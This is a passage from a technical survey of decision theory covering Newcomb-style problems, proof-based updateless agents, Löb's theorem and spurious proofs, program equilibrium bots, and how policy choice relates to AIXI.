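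Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make their claim only for fair problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and its payoff depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because an agent's reasons for taking one box do not affect its payoff.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their definition of a fair problem is incomplete. Imagine someone who has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Payoffs depend only on actions, so the problem meets the definition, but the FDT agent always matches its copy and loses, while a CDT agent may win. A fairer comparison would have the CDT agent face a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one decision theory into a matching problem for another.

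Schwarz argues that the definition also begs the question, because the theories disagree about what an outcome depends on. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can no longer influence. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes the competing notions more precise by imagining a policymaker who can impose one decision theory on a whole population, for example through education. He scores a theory d by E[U(d)], the average utility that would result if everyone followed it. All theories can then be compared on the same measure, without relying on their own definitions of expected utility.

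He also proposes a new rule, personal decision theory (PDT). In his definitions, CDT and EDT agents use population averages, whereas a PDT agent picks the act that its model predicts will give that individual agent the most utility. For example, suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and abstaining is better for the rest, with a utility of 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. If everyone uses CDT with correct beliefs about the population, they all smoke and average 0.6, but if everyone uses PDT with correct beliefs about themselves, they each pick the option that is better for them and average 1.

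Sjölander proves that PDT scores at least as well as any other theory, and CDT at least as well as EDT, under two assumptions. Each agent's model must be correct in the respects that its theory uses, and the theory must affect the agent's utility only through the act it prescribes. The result for PDT is not very surprising, because a correct personal model specifies exactly how each act would turn out for the agent.

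The assumption that a theory affects utility only through the act is a causal version of fairness. Newcomb's problem violates it if the agent's decision theory influences the forecast, for example through the agent's body language or brain activity. Sjölander then uses a weaker assumption, that theories prescribing the same act to everyone give the same probability of each forecast. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by fairness.

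Let x be the small sum, z the large sum, and q_d the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows theory d. CDT and PDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough:

E[U(CDT)] = E[U(PDT)] = x + z(1 − q_CDT)

E[U(EDT)] = z(1 − q_EDT)

CDT scores higher than EDT only when q_CDT − q_EDT is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts. EDT therefore scores higher if imposing CDT instead would raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the imposed theory doesn't affect the forecast, CDT scores $1,000 higher.

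Sjölander's score is itself a standard applied before the evidence arrives, because the policymaker intervenes before the predictor acts. It can show which theory to teach, but it leaves open whether someone who already faces the boxes should follow that theory.

### Predictors that could exist

MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem would not involve running the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could beat chance just by knowing the agent's nationality. Functional decision theory (FDT) would probably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill argues that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

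He also doubts that there is a sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. If a physical process that merely correlates with the agent's choice were gradually made more like a predictor, FDT's advice would flip at some point. FDT does not specify where the line falls, which is more troubling than the sudden change. The change itself is not a serious defect, since any rule that maximises expected utility changes its advice when the values of two options cross.

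Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, argues for CDT using predictors of this realistic kind in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He describes a facility that examines participants and may also know their age, education and birthplace. It fills the boxes using statistical patterns before giving participants ample time to think. Its predictions need only be more than 50.05% accurate for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal argues that picturing such a facility concretely makes it clear that participants should take both boxes.

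This is persuasive when the forecast rests on facts that the participant's policy does not affect. A causal version of the advance standard then agrees, because a different policy would leave the forecast unchanged. The question is harder if a participant's earlier habits of reasoning affect the examination even slightly. By Sjölander's measure, a difference of more than 0.001 in the forecast would then favour teaching people to take one box. But someone who begins to deliberate only after the boxes are filled still cannot change their contents.

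Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell whether it was the real participant. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box, as it did for Cooper and colleagues' agents that suspect they are simulations. If the predictor combines several unreliable simulations, a participant may do best by choosing at random.

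His defence of CDT covers both kinds of predictor. But one-boxing in the simulated case requires the simulation to care about what the real participant receives, and the selfish agent in Bomb would not care about that.

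## Deriving the consequences of a choice by proof

UDT1.1 needs a "mathematical intuition" M to supply the consequences of each input-output mapping, but Dai did not specify how M works. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who took part in the same discussions, replaced M with a search for formal proofs. His agents were the first versions of updateless decision theory with every step written out.

### An agent that proves theorems about its own choice

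*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010) models the world as a deterministic program, world(), which takes no input and returns a utility. As it runs, it calls agent(), which returns an action. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so it faces no randomness and no hidden facts. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let action 1 be taking one box and action 2 be taking both:

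```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The call to agent() that fills box2 stands for the prediction, and the call in the last line stands for the choice. The agent works as follows:

```
def agent():
    search all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form
        "agent() == a implies world() == u"
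    return the a that appears with the largest u
```

The agent finds short proofs that action 1 implies a utility of 1,000,000 and that action 2 implies a utility of 1,000. Both implications follow from the code of world(), whatever agent() contains. It therefore takes one box.

This agent doesn't have to be told where it is in the world. If world() called a differently written program that provably gives the same output as agent(), the agent's proofs would cover that program too, whereas in a TDT graph somebody has to draw the connection. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) describes such an agent as controlling a constant program, one with no parameters for the agent to set.

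Soares and Fallenstein give a similar algorithm in the second of their two attempts to formalise the consequences of a choice. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. Let E() be the environment and A() the agent, which here outputs a policy:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
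    for each policy π:
        if PA proves "A() = π implies E() = o": return π
return the first policy on the list
```

Soares and Fallenstein apply this algorithm to retro blackmail, in which a researcher has stolen the agent's source code. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The algorithm searches for a proof that some policy leads to 0. It finds no such proof for paying, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It refuses because it can prove that refusing leads to 0. The stolen copy would refuse too, so the researcher would leave the agent alone.

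These agents use "implies" in the logician's sense, in which "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. A deterministic agent takes only one action, so "if the agent takes another action, then Q" is true for any Q. For example, if the agent takes one box, then "two-boxing implies a utility of 5,000,000" is true.

Slepnev's first agent is safe from such statements because it acts on the largest utility it finds. If it proved that two-boxing implies 5,000,000, it would take both boxes and receive 1,000, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible if its axioms are true. A statement that undervalues an action does no harm as long as the agent also finds the proof of the correct, larger value. Agents that search in other ways don't have this protection.

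### Löb's theorem

The mistakes that these other agents make come from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". Most mathematicians believe that whatever PA proves is true, so they accept □P → P for every statement P. Löb's theorem concerns when PA itself can prove □P → P:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. For example, if PA could prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true if it has a proof in PA, then PA would also prove the Riemann hypothesis. When P is a contradiction, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

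The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if PA proves L, then P". Logicians have a standard way of constructing such self-referring sentences. Assume that PA proves □P → P. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves "if PA proves L, then P", because that is what L amounts to.
2. PA can check proofs, so it also proves that it proves L.
3. From these two results, PA proves P.
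4. By the assumption, P is true.

PA has now proved that if it proves L, then P is true. This statement is L itself, so PA proves L. Given a proof of L, the first three steps produce a proof of P.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that knows its own code and the code of its universe, yet takes the $5:

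```
def U():
    return A()        # the agent receives the bill it picks

def A():
    search for a proof, for x and y in {0, 5, 10}, of
        "(A() = 5 implies U() = x) and (A() = 10 implies U() = y)"
    if it finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent should take the $5 only if it proves that $5 is the better choice, which looks impossible. But let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The derivation goes as follows:

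1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof. Since x = 5 is larger than y = 0, it returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true, because its condition is false. Both halves of P are therefore true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
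6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no logical error and P is true. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. A longer search makes the mistake more certain, because the agent takes the $5 whenever the search is long enough to reach the spurious proof.

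The agent treats its two options differently, taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent without a default. It searches for proofs of each action's utility, keeps the first utility it can prove for each, and takes the action with the higher one. Suppose PA proves that this agent takes the $5. PA then also proves that it does not take the $10, so PA proves every statement about what the $10 would yield, including that it would yield nothing. If that is the first proof the agent finds about the $10's utility, it takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA then does prove that the agent takes the $5.

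This argument also requires the agent to know that a proof of "the $10 yields nothing" would come before any proof that gives the $10 another value. If the argument worked without this requirement, a parallel argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that searches for proofs.

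### Taking any action it proves it will not take

Nesov suggested a repair. Before it compares utilities, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. People who work on these agents call the check "playing chicken with the universe". *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) builds the check into this agent, where S is a formal system such as PA:

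```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a u such that S proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
        if there is none: give up
    return the a with the largest u
```

In the five-and-ten problem, S can prove from the universe's code that taking the $5 bill yields 5 and taking the $10 bill yields 10. Suppose S also proved that taking the $10 yields 0. The utility cannot be both 10 and 0, so S would have proved that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would then immediately take the $10, making what S proved false. If S proves only truths, the agent therefore finds only the correct values and takes the $10. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and notes that it also applies to the prisoner's dilemma between copies.

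As a result, S cannot prove which option the agent will take. If S proved that the agent takes the $10, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $5, and the agent would take the $5. Someone who trusts S can still work out from outside S that the agent takes the $10, but this reasoning assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove.

Slepnev's agent determines whether S proves a statement by consulting a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof stops only if the proof exists, so the oracle can determine whether there is one. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary program can do what the oracle does, so nobody can run this agent. An ordinary program could search forever for a proof that does not exist.

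With the oracle, Slepnev's agent is guaranteed to take an action if S proves that the action is optimal. The guarantee doesn't cover worlds in which some action has no provable utility, where the agent gives up. Slepnev noted that such worlds often arise in games between different players. The procedure also assumes that the agent can tell which of two utilities is larger. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that this holds for fractions but can fail for arbitrary real numbers, even with an oracle.

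Benson-Tilsen finds the repair unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also leaves open whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the check. But his main result suggests that something like the check is unavoidable. He studies agents that have an oracle and know the order in which they test possible utilities for each action. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent takes the $5 if the first value it tests for the $10 is below both 5 and the first value it tests for the $5.

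The only order that guarantees the best action in every universe Benson-Tilsen considers is to test the highest conceivable utility first, for every action. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action yields this highest utility. The agent would then choose an action it had assigned the highest utility, and Benson-Tilsen shows that PA would have proved a falsehood. Testing the highest utility first has the same effect as Nesov's check. Slepnev's first agent and Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm avoid the trap for the same reason, since both favour the highest utility they can prove.

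### Search limits and search order

An agent without an oracle must eventually stop searching for proofs. Slepnev's 2010 agent stops at a fixed proof length. In 2011 he criticised this limit as a "magic constant" that cannot be derived from the program for the universe. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the correct proofs. Without a limit, an agent that stops as soon as it has a value for each action may find a spurious proof first.

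Searching for short proofs first seems to help in the five-and-ten problem, where the correct proofs are very short, and Demski and Garrabrant agree that an agent that does this takes the $10. But correct proofs get longer as the universe gets more complex, while a spurious proof can stay about as short.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) shows how an agent that acts on proofs can choose a worse action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. If the agent receives a valid proof that some action is best, it takes that action. Let X be the statement that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. A second program, Q, searches for a proof of X and gives it to the agent if it finds one. If X has a proof, the agent takes action 1 and receives 5. The claim about the other actions is then true because the agent takes none of them, so X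 is true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof, and the agent receives 5 instead of 10.

The agent checked the proof correctly, so guaranteeing that every proof is valid does not protect it. Whoever chooses which valid proofs the agent sees can choose its action. Slepnev adds that a designer could build a program like Q by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it returns 10. The correct proof has to follow that calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it doesn't depend on what the other actions really yield. An agent that starts with whichever action is likely to have the shorter proofs may then take action 1. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice for the wrong reason.

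The ability to prove more can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human can't predict the agent but knows that it is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent proves that she will write 9, so it writes 1, its best reply. She earns $9 and the agent $1. The agent's choice is optimal against somebody who writes 9 regardless, but she writes 9 only because the agent can predict her so well.

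### Programs that read each other's source code

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once after reading each other's source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against an equally cooperative program with one extra comment in its code. The paper's program FairBot instead cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot.

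FairBot cannot be exploited if PA proves only truths. It cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so whenever FairBot cooperates, its opponent does too. Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot finds no such proof and defects.

When FairBot plays against itself, each copy seems to wait for a proof about the other, and one might expect both searches to fail. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

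1. By its definition, FairBot cooperates with itself if PA proves P. In symbols, □P → P.
2. This follows from FairBot's code, so PA proves it.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. Each copy finds the proof and cooperates.

The two programs need not be identical. Suppose F and G both follow FairBot's rule but are written in different languages. If PA proves that both cooperate, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate, as before.

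A FairBot that runs in practice has to stop searching at some point, so let FairBot_k be the version that looks only at proofs of up to k characters. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not cover FairBot_k, because □P allows proofs of any length. But a version of the theorem for bounded proofs shows that FairBot_k also cooperates with itself when k is large enough, so mutual cooperation does not require an oracle.

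FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though FairBot could defect and earn 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second condition. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and if PA, together with the assumption that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot both meet the second condition, and an argument like the one for FairBot then shows that PrudentBot achieves mutual cooperation with each of them. The consistency assumption is necessary because proving that either of them defects against DefectBot requires proving that PA has no proof of a falsehood, which PA cannot do alone.

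LaVictoire and colleagues write these programs as formulas of provability logic, in which the operator □ stands for "it is provable that". A mechanical calculation then gives the outcome of any match between such programs, without a search through proofs. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate UDT agents with a halting oracle into the same kind of formula.

These results fall short of a theory of how rational agents cooperate. FairBot does not calculate the utility of its options. Its designer chose mutual cooperation as the goal in advance, which is easy in a symmetric game. Slepnev made the same criticism of cooperation by Löb's theorem in the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He considered games between identical programs with identical payoffs trivial when an oracle is available, but he had no approach to games with unequal payoffs. Also,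 no program does best against every opponent. PrudentBot, for example, would do badly against an opponent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot.

### Provable conditionals that give the wrong counterfactual

Proof-based UDT was supposed to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently, but it can do so only for the agent that runs the search. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low" in an environment where High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. Suppose somebody uses their algorithm to find this program's best option, and it happens to test Med before High. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3, and the algorithm recommends Med.

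The algorithm does not make this mistake when it analyses itself, because if it did, it would return Med and contradict the proof. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a method that relies on this trick captures what "would happen" means. They also ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent with options, since a rock with "Low" written on it behaves the same way.

Demski's Troll Bridge problem shows that an agent using Nesov's check can still make a mistake, even about its own options. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay put, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of bad reasoning, and an explosion is worth −10. In the logical version, the bridge explodes if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Nearly every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the agent should cross.

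Consider Slepnev's agent with the halting oracle, using PA and checking first whether it can prove that it will not cross. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10":

1. Suppose PA proves Q. PA also proves that staying yields 0.
2. If the check finds nothing, these are the only values that PA proves for the two actions, since a second value for either would amount to a proof that the agent does not take it. The agent therefore stays.
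3. If the agent nevertheless crosses, the check must have made it cross, so PA proves that it does not cross.
4. PA can verify that such a proof makes the agent cross. It therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10, which makes Q true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, so it proves □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, it proves Q.

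The agent proves that crossing yields −10, so it stays. This is consistent with Slepnev's guarantee, because PA proves that crossing is worse. The problem is that in the proof, crossing is a sign that PA is inconsistent, much as refusing to pay is a sign of termites to an EDT agent in XOR blackmail.

A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested filtering out spurious conditionals by looking at their proofs, rejecting "P implies Q" if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove P or prove Q. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that raises a more basic difficulty. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1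 implies a utility of 10.

Suppose this agent takes action 1. The required proof must then exist in PA, and PA can prove that this proof makes the agent take action 1. PA therefore proves that the utility is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do that only if it is inconsistent, so the utility is 0. This reasoning can be carried out within PA, so PA proves that action 1 implies a utility of 0, although action 1 would intuitively yield 10.

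PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1. If it could, it would also prove that action 1 implies a utility of 10, and the agent would take action 1. A test based on proof length therefore cannot reject this conditional by finding a short disproof of its condition, so spurious conditionals can arise even when the agent has not worked out what it will do.

Replacing proofs with probabilities brings back EDT's difficulty with actions of probability zero. If the agent assigns such an action a tiny probability, it may imagine the wrong circumstances for taking it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps turning left even if the right-hand path is better.

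Truthfulness is not a sufficient test for the probabilities either. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world in which action 1 is worth 1,000 and action 2 is worth 5. An agent whose M assigns a 99% probability to both "action 1 yields 1" and "action 2 yields 5" takes action 2. Both statements are then true, so the agent takes the worse action even though M assigned high probabilities only to true statements.

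An agent can gather evidence about its options by occasionally taking an action at random, if it cannot predict when it will do so. But a random act may have different effects from a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a small chance of a random theft, so the agent could learn from its experiments that stealing is profitable. If the agent then made stealing its normal behaviour, the interviewer would foresee this and not hire it.

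## How policy choice relates to AIXI

UDT1.1 chooses a complete policy before it considers any evidence. AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, updates on every observation and picks one action at a time. The two procedures lead to the same actions unless the environment depends on the agent's policy.

### AIXI's formula

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle t, it performs an action a_t and receives a percept x_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_t. It lasts for m cycles and tries to collect as much total reward as possible. In cycle k, it performs

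a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{x_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{x_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_{q : q(a_1…a_m) = x_1…x_m} 2^{−ℓ(q)}

The last sum ranges over programs q, each a candidate for the true environment. The condition q(a_1…a_m) = x_1…x_m means that q prints these percepts when it receives these actions. The actions and percepts before cycle k are the ones that actually occurred, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed different percepts. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns through this elimination. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

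Each remaining program has a weight of 2^{−ℓ(q)}, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Every additional bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. These weights come from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which he proposed in the 1960s for predicting sequences.

The rest of the formula computes a plan for the remaining cycles. The sums average over percepts that AIXI cannot control, and the maxima pick its actions. The sums and maxima alternate because AIXI sees x_k before it chooses a_{k+1}. The calculation starts at the right of the formula by finding the best last action for each possible preceding history, then works back to the present.

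Suppose one cycle remains and two programs are still consistent with the history. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. A 12-bit program gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and right scores 1 × 3 = 3, in units of 2^{−12}, and AIXI goes left. Dividing by the total weight of 5 would turn the scores into expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 without changing their order. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* points out that one can leave out this division in general for the same reason. If an earlier percept had contradicted the 10-bit program, AIXI would go right.

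### Why advance planning and updating agree

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the best agent in two ways. Under one definition, it follows the policy with the highest expected total reward before the first cycle:

π* = argmax_π Σ_q w_q · V(π, q)

Here w_q is the prior probability of environment q, and V(π, q) is the total reward that π collects in q. Under the other definition, the agent updates on its history in each cycle and plans the remaining cycles by alternating maxima and sums. Hutter states that the two definitions give the same actions when the lifetime m is fixed. Using Solomonoff's weights for w_q gives AIXI.

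The agreement depends on how the probability of a complete history z factors in an ordinary environment:

P(z | π) = P(x_1 | a_1) · P(x_2 | a_1 x_1 a_2) · … · P(x_m | a_1 x_1 … a_m)

Each action in this product is the one that π prescribes at that point. Now take a history h that ends just before cycle k, and change only the action π(h). This action appears only in the factors for cycle k and later, and only along complete histories that pass through h. Splitting the expected utility by whether h occurs, as in the discussion of dynamic consistency, gives

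EU(π) = P(h | π) · V(h, π) + C

where V(h, π) is the expected total reward given h, and C is the contribution of all the histories that avoid h. Changing π(h) can change V(h, π), but it leaves P(h | π) and C alone. If P(h | π) is positive, the change raises the advance value exactly when it raises V(h, π), the quantity that an updating agent maximises.

V(h, π) also depends on what the policy does after h, so the proof starts with the histories just before the last cycle, where no later actions remain. It picks the best action at each of them, then moves back one cycle and does the same with those later actions fixed. AIXI's formula performs this calculation.

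AIXI does not know which program is its environment, but the weighted average over programs factors in the same way. Whether a program is consistent with the history h depends only on the actions and percepts in h. As in Dai's urn example, rescaling the weights of the consistent programs cannot affect the choice. Apart from ties, a UDT1.1 agent that used AIXI's programs and weights, and total reward as its utility, would therefore act like AIXI in every history it had a positive probability of reaching.

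This explains why *From AGI to ASI* (2026) can describe AIXI both as planning with continually updated beliefs and as maximising expected reward averaged over the universal prior. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives the updating from the choice of a policy. It starts with an agent that assigns probabilities to environments and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. It then adds a principle of consistency over time, under which the environments that the agent's observations haven't ruled out must keep the same relative probabilities. This gives AIXI's rule of eliminating the other environments.

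The agreement does not extend to histories that the best policy never reaches. These histories have probability zero, so the advance calculation does not restrict what the agent would do in them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) defines AIXI more strictly, as a policy that attains the highest possible value after every history. The difference does not affect the agent's reward in an ordinary environment, but it can matter when a predictor is present, because the predictor may respond to what the agent would do in a history that never occurs.

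The fixed lifetime also matters because it lets the agent follow its original plan. Suppose a prize starts at 1 and grows by 1 every cycle until the agent takes it. An agent that always counts only the next two rewards plans to wait one cycle and then take the larger prize. It makes the same plan again in the next cycle, so it keeps waiting. An agent with a fixed lifetime plans from the beginning to take the prize in the last cycle, and it does.

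AIXI chooses an optimal policy for its class of hypotheses, but only by the standard of its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that it will receive no further reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI with this prior may follow that policy forever, even if the policy is poor, because it never tries the departure that would correct the belief. Choosing the whole policy in advance would not help, since departing looks equally bad from the start under the same prior.

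### A tree in which the agreement fails

A light turns red or green with equal probability, and the agent then either presses a button or leaves it alone. The payoff is −2 for pressing on red, 1 for pressing on green, and 0 for not pressing. In the ordinary version of the game, these are the only payoffs. In the policy-dependent version, a perfect predictor adds 10 to the payoff on green if the agent would have pressed on red.

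| Policy | Expected value, ordinary version | Expected value, policy-dependent version |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | 0 | 0 |
| Press on red only | −1 | 4 |
| Press on green only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always press | −0.5 | 4.5 |

In the ordinary version, pressing on red lowers the advance value by 1, whatever the agent does on green. An agent that has seen red calculates a loss of 2, because it no longer multiplies the loss by the probability of red. Under both calculations, the best policy is to press only on green.

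In the policy-dependent version, the action on red also affects the green branch:

EU(π) = ½ · R(red) + ½ · R(green) + ½ · B

R(red) and R(green) are the direct payoffs of the agent's actions, and B is 10 if π presses on red and 0 otherwise. When the agent observes red, the bonus belongs to C, the contribution of the histories that avoid red, so C is no longer constant. Pressing on red now raises the advance value by 4, but an agent that has updated on red still sees only a loss of 2. It therefore presses only on green and expects 0.5, although it could have expected 4.5.

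AIXI cannot represent the second game as a policy-dependent environment. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, and each machine has a private work tape that the other cannot read. The environment therefore receives the agent's actions one by one, but not the policy that produces them.

Experience may not reveal this omission. For any policy π, fixing the first argument of e(π, h) at π gives an ordinary environment that assigns every percept the same probability as e does. For example, an agent that never presses on red never receives the bonus, so a program in which green gives no bonus predicts all the agent's percepts correctly.

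### Rewards that depend on the agent's uncertainty

AIXI's framework also excludes rewards that depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each option. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) divides an agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which picks the act. The epistemic system assigns a positive probability to every option the decision system might pick.

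Hoang then imagines n closed boxes, of which the agent may take one. A predictor has the epistemic system's data and prior, so it can calculate the probability that the system assigns to each choice. It puts a reward of 1 in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n and leaves the others empty. Such a box must exist because the probabilities sum to one. The epistemic system can do the same calculation and work out which box holds the reward, but it still assigns a probability of at most 1/n to the agent taking that box. It therefore assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to the agent taking an empty one.

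The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI's framework assumes that

E[R | X, P(X) = p] = E[R | X, P(X) = q]

for every act X and all probabilities p and q. Here R is the reward and P(X) is the agent's own probability of doing X. Once the history and the act are given, the environment's response cannot vary with the policy, so it cannot vary with the agent's uncertainty about that policy either. Hoang notes that this makes AIXI's expected reward a linear function of the probabilities with which it acts.

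Suppose there are two boxes, the agent takes box 1 with probability c, and the epistemic system knows c. If the boxes have fixed contents R_1 and R_2, the expected reward is cR_1 + (1 − c)R_2. This is linear in c, so one of the two pure choices is always at least as good as any mixture. With Hoang's predictor, the expected reward is c when c is at most ½ and 1 − c when c is larger. This reaches its maximum of ½ at c = ½, so the agent does best by taking each box with probability ½.

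The absent-minded driver's payoff, 4c − 3c², also peaks between the two pure choices. In both problems, the agent has a best policy but cannot find it by treating its current act as independent of its own probabilities. Hoang's theorem thus rules out any guarantee that the agent's epistemic system will rate its choice as best, but the agent may still choose the best policy.

### Sequential versions of CDT and EDT

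Everitt and colleagues study agents that, unlike AIXI, treat their own actions as evidence about a hidden state. Their model μ gives probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. To extend the standard rules over several steps, let h now include past actions as well as percepts, let u(x) be the utility of a percept, and let π_later be the policy's responses from the next step onward. The value of taking action a and then following π is one of the following:

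Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ_x μ(x | h, a) · [u(x) + V(hax)]

Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ_x μ(x | h, a, π_later) · [u(x) + V(hax)]

Causal: V(h, a) = Σ_x μ(x | h, do(a)) · [u(x) + V(hax)]

V(hax) is the value of continuing with π after the next percept, and it is zero after the last step. Each theory recommends a policy that picks the highest-valued action at every history, so the policy is dynamically consistent.

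An action-evidential agent treats its next action as evidence about the hidden state. A policy-evidential agent also treats its plans for later steps as evidence, including plans for situations that may never arise. CDT has only one sequential version because intervening on an action gives no evidence about the hidden state. Intervening on all the later actions as well deletes the factors that link them to that state. The probabilities of the later percepts then sum to one, so the prediction for the next percept is the same as if the agent had intervened on the next action alone.

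The variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box shows how the three values differ. Everitt and colleagues calculate them for a predictor that is right 99% of the time, when the box is equally likely to be full or empty:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
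| Do not look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Do not look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

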